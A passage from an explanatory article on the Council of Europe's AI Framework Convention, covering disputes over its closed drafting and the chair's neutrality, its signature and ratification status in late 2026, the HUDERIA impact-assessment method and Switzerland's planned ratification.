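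It is less clear how the group came about. Euractiv reported in January 2023 that the United States had asked for it so that countries' positions would not become public. Its unnamed sources said the committee had never formally decided on the proposal, but the secretariat had put it in the minutes anyway under American pressure. The committee's record of decisions (Council of Europe, 2022) does include the drafting group, but this does not settle the matter, because the sources were saying the record was wrong.

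Hoxtell writes that governments suggested excluding outside groups from the drafting, and that the European Commission, like the United States, accepted limits on these groups' role.

Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American think tank that followed the talks from the start, publicly opposed closed drafting. In Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023), he, Merve Hickok and Karine Caunes argued that it broke with the CAI's terms of reference. They wrote that the Council of Europe had let civil society help shape its updated data protection convention, and that the preparatory committee had also been open. They blamed non-member states for the change, and the European Commission for slowing the talks to protect the AI Act. Rotenberg later told Swissinfo that the closed group had been a "red flag". He also thought an AI treaty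 had to cover companies because they posed the greatest threat.

Schneider answered in Swissinfo that delegates can find a compromise, and convince their governments that they did everything possible, only if they feel comfortable. Officials also told Hoxtell that positions had been leaking and that a smaller group was faster. These are ordinary reasons for closing negotiations, but they do not address Rotenberg's point that the Council of Europe had managed without doing so before. The secrecy also made it harder for Schneider to defend himself, since outsiders could not check how he ran the meetings.

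Euractiv's unnamed sources later directly accused the chair and the secretariat of bias, saying they had pushed the arguments of the United States and other observer states and set aside opposing ones. An earlier Euractiv article, *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty* (2023), had reported that the secretariat was tolerating the opt-in idea to attract more countries. One unnamed source suggested that the secretariat also hoped for American money to promote the treaty, but this claim did not concern Schneider.

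Schneider called the accusation unfair and said all sides complained that he gave their position too little attention. He described himself as a moderator who was not allowed to express an opinion. He said that, if in doubt, he would include one more proposal in a document, even if he was sure it would never win a majority.

The published drafts fit his account better than his critics'. Both texts he prepared in 2023 covered companies, including the one that came after the American proposal. The December draft had three options on companies and four on national security, which suggests that the committee kept everyone's proposals. The final text also went against the United States on national security. None of this rules out bias in how he ran closed meetings, especially in early 2024, when the important concessions came. But the sources behind the accusation gave no public example of an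 argument he suppressed.

The open letter from more than 90 NGOs and academics is weaker evidence against Schneider than it may seem, because the signatories were objecting to what governments wanted rather than to how he chaired the talks. They asked the negotiating states to cover the public and private sectors alike, which shows how unpopular opt-in was with civil society.

Switzerland's own interests are a more reasonable cause for suspicion. Its delegation sided with the United States in the main dispute while a Swiss official chaired the talks. Euractiv also suggested that a diplomatic success would help Alain Berset, a former Swiss minister then running for Secretary General of the Council of Europe. Berset, who got the post later in 2024, declined to comment. Schneider dismissed the theory, saying he had spoken to Berset two or three times in 13 years. There is no public evidence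 for it beyond the coincidence. The delegation's position did make Schneider look partial, but chairs of such committees normally come from member states, which have positions of their own.

Schneider was open about wanting a treaty with global reach. He told ANSA (2024) that European and non-European states had written it in "equal cooperation", which overstates the role of the non-European states, since they had no vote. He said that seeking global reach was part of his mandate, and that countries elsewhere would not sign a text that considered only what was good for Europe. Swissinfo objected that the committee's terms of reference did not require as many signatures as possible. Both have a point. The ministers had asked for a treaty that other countries could join, but they had not told him to weaken it to get those countries to join.

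His defenders thought he was being realistic. They told Swissinfo that Council of Europe conventions are usually abstract because each government has to fit them into its own legal system. A treaty without the United States would have left out the country with the largest AI companies, and Schneider argued that American participation mattered to other countries too. The obvious weakness in this argument is that the treaty does not bind the United States without ratification. The US signed it in Vilnius, but American lawmakers had already considered ratification unlikely during the talks.

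But Schneider was not alone in preferring broad participation to an ambitious text that few countries would join. According to Hoxtell, Germany, France, Spain, several other EU members and the Commission did too. That preference gave the United States much influence without a vote, because it could threaten to stay out. Another chair would have faced the same threat, and the member states, which had votes, could have finished a stricter treaty without the Americans if they had wanted one badly enough.

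## What has become of the treaty, and is Switzerland applying it?

In early December 2026, the AI Convention had 21 signatories but only one ratification, from the European Union, so it was not in force and did not bind any Swiss authority. Switzerland has signed it and intends to ratify it, but the government has not yet published a draft of the law it wants to pass first.

### Who has signed and ratified

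Article 30 of the treaty requires at least five signatories, including three Council of Europe members, to ratify it before it can take effect. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month period, which starts when that requirement is met. If four more countries had ratified on 5 December 2026, the period would have ended on 5 March 2027 and the treaty would have taken effect on 1 April.

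The EU counts towards the five but not towards the three, because it is not a member of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists these signatories:

| Group | Signatories | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members outside the EU (15) | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | None |
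| European Union | Signed on behalf of its 27 member states | 15 May 2026 |
| Countries outside the Council of Europe (5) | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | None |

No EU country has signed for itself. Unless one does, the three ratifications by members will have to come from the 15 countries in the first row, so Switzerland's would matter more than its size suggests. Only four members outside the EU have not signed: Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye. Of the 11 observer states that took part in the negotiations, six have not signed: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru.

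The European Parliament consented to the EU's ratification of the treaty by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The EU published the treaty in its official journal on 13 May and ratified it two days later at a ministers' meeting in Chișinău, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

The EU had to declare how it would deal with private companies when it ratified the treaty. It chose to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them through the AI Act. This changes little for the companies, since the Act covers them anyway. Norway has also promised to apply the treaty's obligations to companies, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". The other signatories don't have to declare their choice until they ratify, and any of them can change its declaration later.

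Canada, Israel and Moldova reported in April 2026 that they were trying to speed up ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026). In Britain, Baroness Lloyd, a minister, had praised the treaty that January as a way to establish "a clear international baseline". A few days later, Lord Clement-Jones asked in the House of Lords when Britain would ratify it, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026) records. Britain still had not ratified the treaty by December.

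American ratification looks unlikely. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and a treaty normally needs a two-thirds majority in the US Senate. So far, the Europeans have gained only an American signature in return for their concessions on companies.

Until the treaty enters into force, its members cannot hold the Conference of the Parties, which will discuss problems and recommend how to interpret the text. The requirement that each member report on its measures within two years of joining cannot take effect either. The Council of Europe must also wait until then to invite to join any countries that took no part in the negotiations. South Korea and Egypt both asked in 2026 to follow its work on AI as observers, but they could not yet join the treaty even if they wanted to.

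### CDNET, the committee that replaced the CAI

The CAI's mandate ended in December 2025. The member governments had decided on 18 November to create its successor, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025).

CDNET's mandate runs until the end of 2027. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) makes CDNET the treaty's "custodian" until the Conference of the Parties exists, which mostly means encouraging governments to sign and ratify the treaty. CDNET also continues the CAI's work on assessing AI systems and advises governments on other new technologies. When it first met, in April 2026, its members had not yet decided how far to go beyond AI. They were interested in quantum technologies, neurotechnology and AI companions, among other subjects.

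The CAI's successor, CDNET, has the same leadership. The Council of Europe's *Chair of the CDNET* page lists Mario Hernández Ramos, a professor of constitutional law in Madrid, as chair and Schneider as vice-chair. Schneider's term as vice-chair of the CAI ended with that committee, and he took up the same post in CDNET a few months later. He also represents CDNET on the Council of Europe's committee for media and the information society, where he had worked before the treaty talks.

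Outside groups can still take part as observers. In April CDNET admitted 34 organisations, including AlgorithmWatch CH, a Swiss group that studies automated decisions, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had criticised the closed drafting of the treaty.

### How HUDERIA works

The treaty requires governments to have ways of assessing what AI systems do to people's rights, but it leaves the method to them. The CAI therefore developed HUDERIA, short for "human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment", and adopted the basic method in November 2024. It has four steps. A city that wants to use software to rank job applicants could go through them like this:

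1. **Context-based risk analysis.** The city looks at what the software is for, how the developer built it and how staff will use it. It finds that the software learned from past hiring decisions, which may have favoured men, and that a low score can cost someone a job. If the city found no serious risk to anyone's rights, it could stop here or do a lighter assessment.
2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The city asks the people whom the software could affect, such as applicants and staff representatives. They may know of problems the developer missed, for example that the software marks down gaps in a CV, which are more common among mothers.
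3. **Risk and impact assessment.** The city estimates how serious each harm would be, how many people it would affect, whether anyone could reverse it and how likely it is.
4. **Mitigation plan.** The city decides what to do about the harms. It could have the developer correct the scoring, tell recruiters to review low-scoring applications themselves and give applicants somewhere to complain. If this isn't enough, it should not use the software.

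The city would repeat the relevant steps when the software or its use changes.

HUDERIA is not binding, so a country can comply with the treaty without using it. Government delegations insisted on this point at the CAI's last meeting, in November 2025, where they also adopted more detailed material for the first step. According to the Council of Europe, CDNET adopted guidance in October 2026 on stakeholder engagement and on who is responsible for what in an AI project. Guidelines for public bodies that buy AI systems and templates for the paperwork are due by the end of 2027. These may be the most useful parts for a town hall without AI specialists.

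The Council of Europe has put a good deal of effort into training. About 90 people attended its first HUDERIA academy in June 2025, and local and regional authorities from 18 countries attended another in November 2026. Ukraine has tried the HUDERIA method in a government programme for AI and blockchain start-ups. This shows that officials are interested, but a case where a public authority changed or rejected an AI system because of an assessment would be better evidence that the method has an effect.

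### Switzerland's decision to ratify

The Federal Council decided on 12 February 2025 to ratify the treaty and not to copy the EU's AI Act. It had first commissioned three studies: a legal analysis of the treaty and the AI Act, a review of Swiss law sector by sector, and a comparison of 20 countries. Rösti signed the treaty in Strasbourg on 27 March.

According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government wants to strengthen Switzerland as a place for innovation, protect fundamental rights and increase public trust in AI. It counts economic freedom among those rights, so companies' interests fall under both innovation and fundamental rights. Where the law has to change, the government wants the changes to apply to particular sectors as far as possible, with general rules only in central areas that affect fundamental rights, such as data protection.

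Since then, the Federal Office of Justice has been drafting the binding rules with OFCOM and the foreign ministry. OFCOM coordinates the voluntary measures, such as industry standards, guidelines and companies' promises about how they will use AI.

### The interim report of October 2026

The government originally planned to open the consultation on the draft law by the end of 2026. On 28 October it published interim results and gave spring 2027 as the new date. Neither OFCOM's update nor Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) explained the delay. A few months is not long for a law that affects so many departments, but the government has missed the main deadline it set itself in 2025.

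Both documents it published in October came from the voluntary track. One is a survey of all federal agencies on current and planned AI measures in sectors such as transport, energy, health and the media, which should help the government find out where existing sector rules are sufficient. The other is a guide for associations and companies that want to write their own AI code of conduct. It suggests a procedure and offers ready-made text at three levels of detail.

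This track is ahead because OFCOM can publish a guide without parliament's approval. But the treaty's harder requirements, such as remedies and independent supervision, depend on the binding rules.

### What the draft law has to settle

OFCOM says the draft will contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. Swiss law already covers some of this, but it has gaps, which are clearest in the earlier example of the woman who applied to a supermarket chain.

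The Data Protection Act requires companies to tell people about important decisions that software makes on its own. In most cases, people can ask for a human to review the decision. But if a manager looks at the software's ranking and makes the final choice, the duty may not apply. The draft could extend it to decisions in which software plays a large part.

The Gender Equality Act prohibits discrimination in hiring, and rejected applicants who suspect discrimination can demand written reasons. The Act makes discrimination easier to prove in disputes over pay, promotion or dismissal, but not over hiring. A woman rejected by hiring software would therefore have to prove how it treated her, although the employer and the developer have most of the evidence. Switzerland also has no general law against discrimination by private companies, so someone who suspects age bias would have even weaker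 legal protection.

The treaty requires at least one independent supervisory body with enough powers, expertise and money. Switzerland could give the task to a single authority, perhaps the federal data protection commissioner, or divide it among existing regulators. Dividing it suits the sector-by-sector approach, but someone would still have to oversee software that companies use in every sector.

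Switzerland has not yet made its declaration on private companies. Its delegation supported the weaker option during the talks, and its plan relies partly on voluntary measures, so its declaration seems more likely to resemble Ukraine's than Norway's.

The cantons will account for much of the public sector's use of AI, because they run most of the police, schools and public hospitals. The only reservation the treaty allows lets federal states limit their obligations to fit the division of powers between central and regional governments. If Switzerland uses it broadly, the treaty could have less effect on the authorities that people deal with most.

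### The case for and against the lean approach

The government argues that a mix of binding and voluntary measures gives people more legal certainty while leaving room for a technology that changes quickly. Sector rules have an advantage because the health authorities know more about diagnostic software than a new AI regulator would, and the risks of a self-driving train have little in common with those of a news feed. A Swiss copy of the AI Act would also do little for exporters, who must follow the EU's own act when they sell AI systems there, and it would add work for companies that only do business in Switzerland.

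The treaty's critics wanted the same rules for companies as for governments, and a voluntary code does not meet that demand. Companies that were already careful are probably the most likely to adopt one, and a job applicant usually cannot sue an employer for ignoring a code it never signed.

Recruitment is a good test because supermarkets, banks and hospitals can all use the same software, so no single sector's rules will cover it. The AI Act classifies such software as high-risk and places duties directly on the developer and the employer. Switzerland could close this gap without copying the whole Act, by extending the duty to inform people and making discrimination in hiring easier to prove. Both changes would fit the government's plan for a few general rules on fundamental rights. If the draft leaves such cases to codes of conduct, the critics will have the better argument.

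### What remains before ratification

A Swiss consultation normally lasts at least three months. Cantons, parties and interest groups comment on the draft, and the government revises it. The government then sends the bill and the treaty to parliament, where both chambers have to approve them. After that, opponents have 100 days to collect 50,000 signatures for a referendum, and if they succeed, the voters decide.

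Switzerland also elects a new parliament in October 2027, so the current one will probably not vote on the bill. Ratification before 2028 would be surprisingly quick, and a referendum could delay it further. When Geneva hosts the AI summit in June 2027, Switzerland will almost certainly have signed the treaty but not ratified it.
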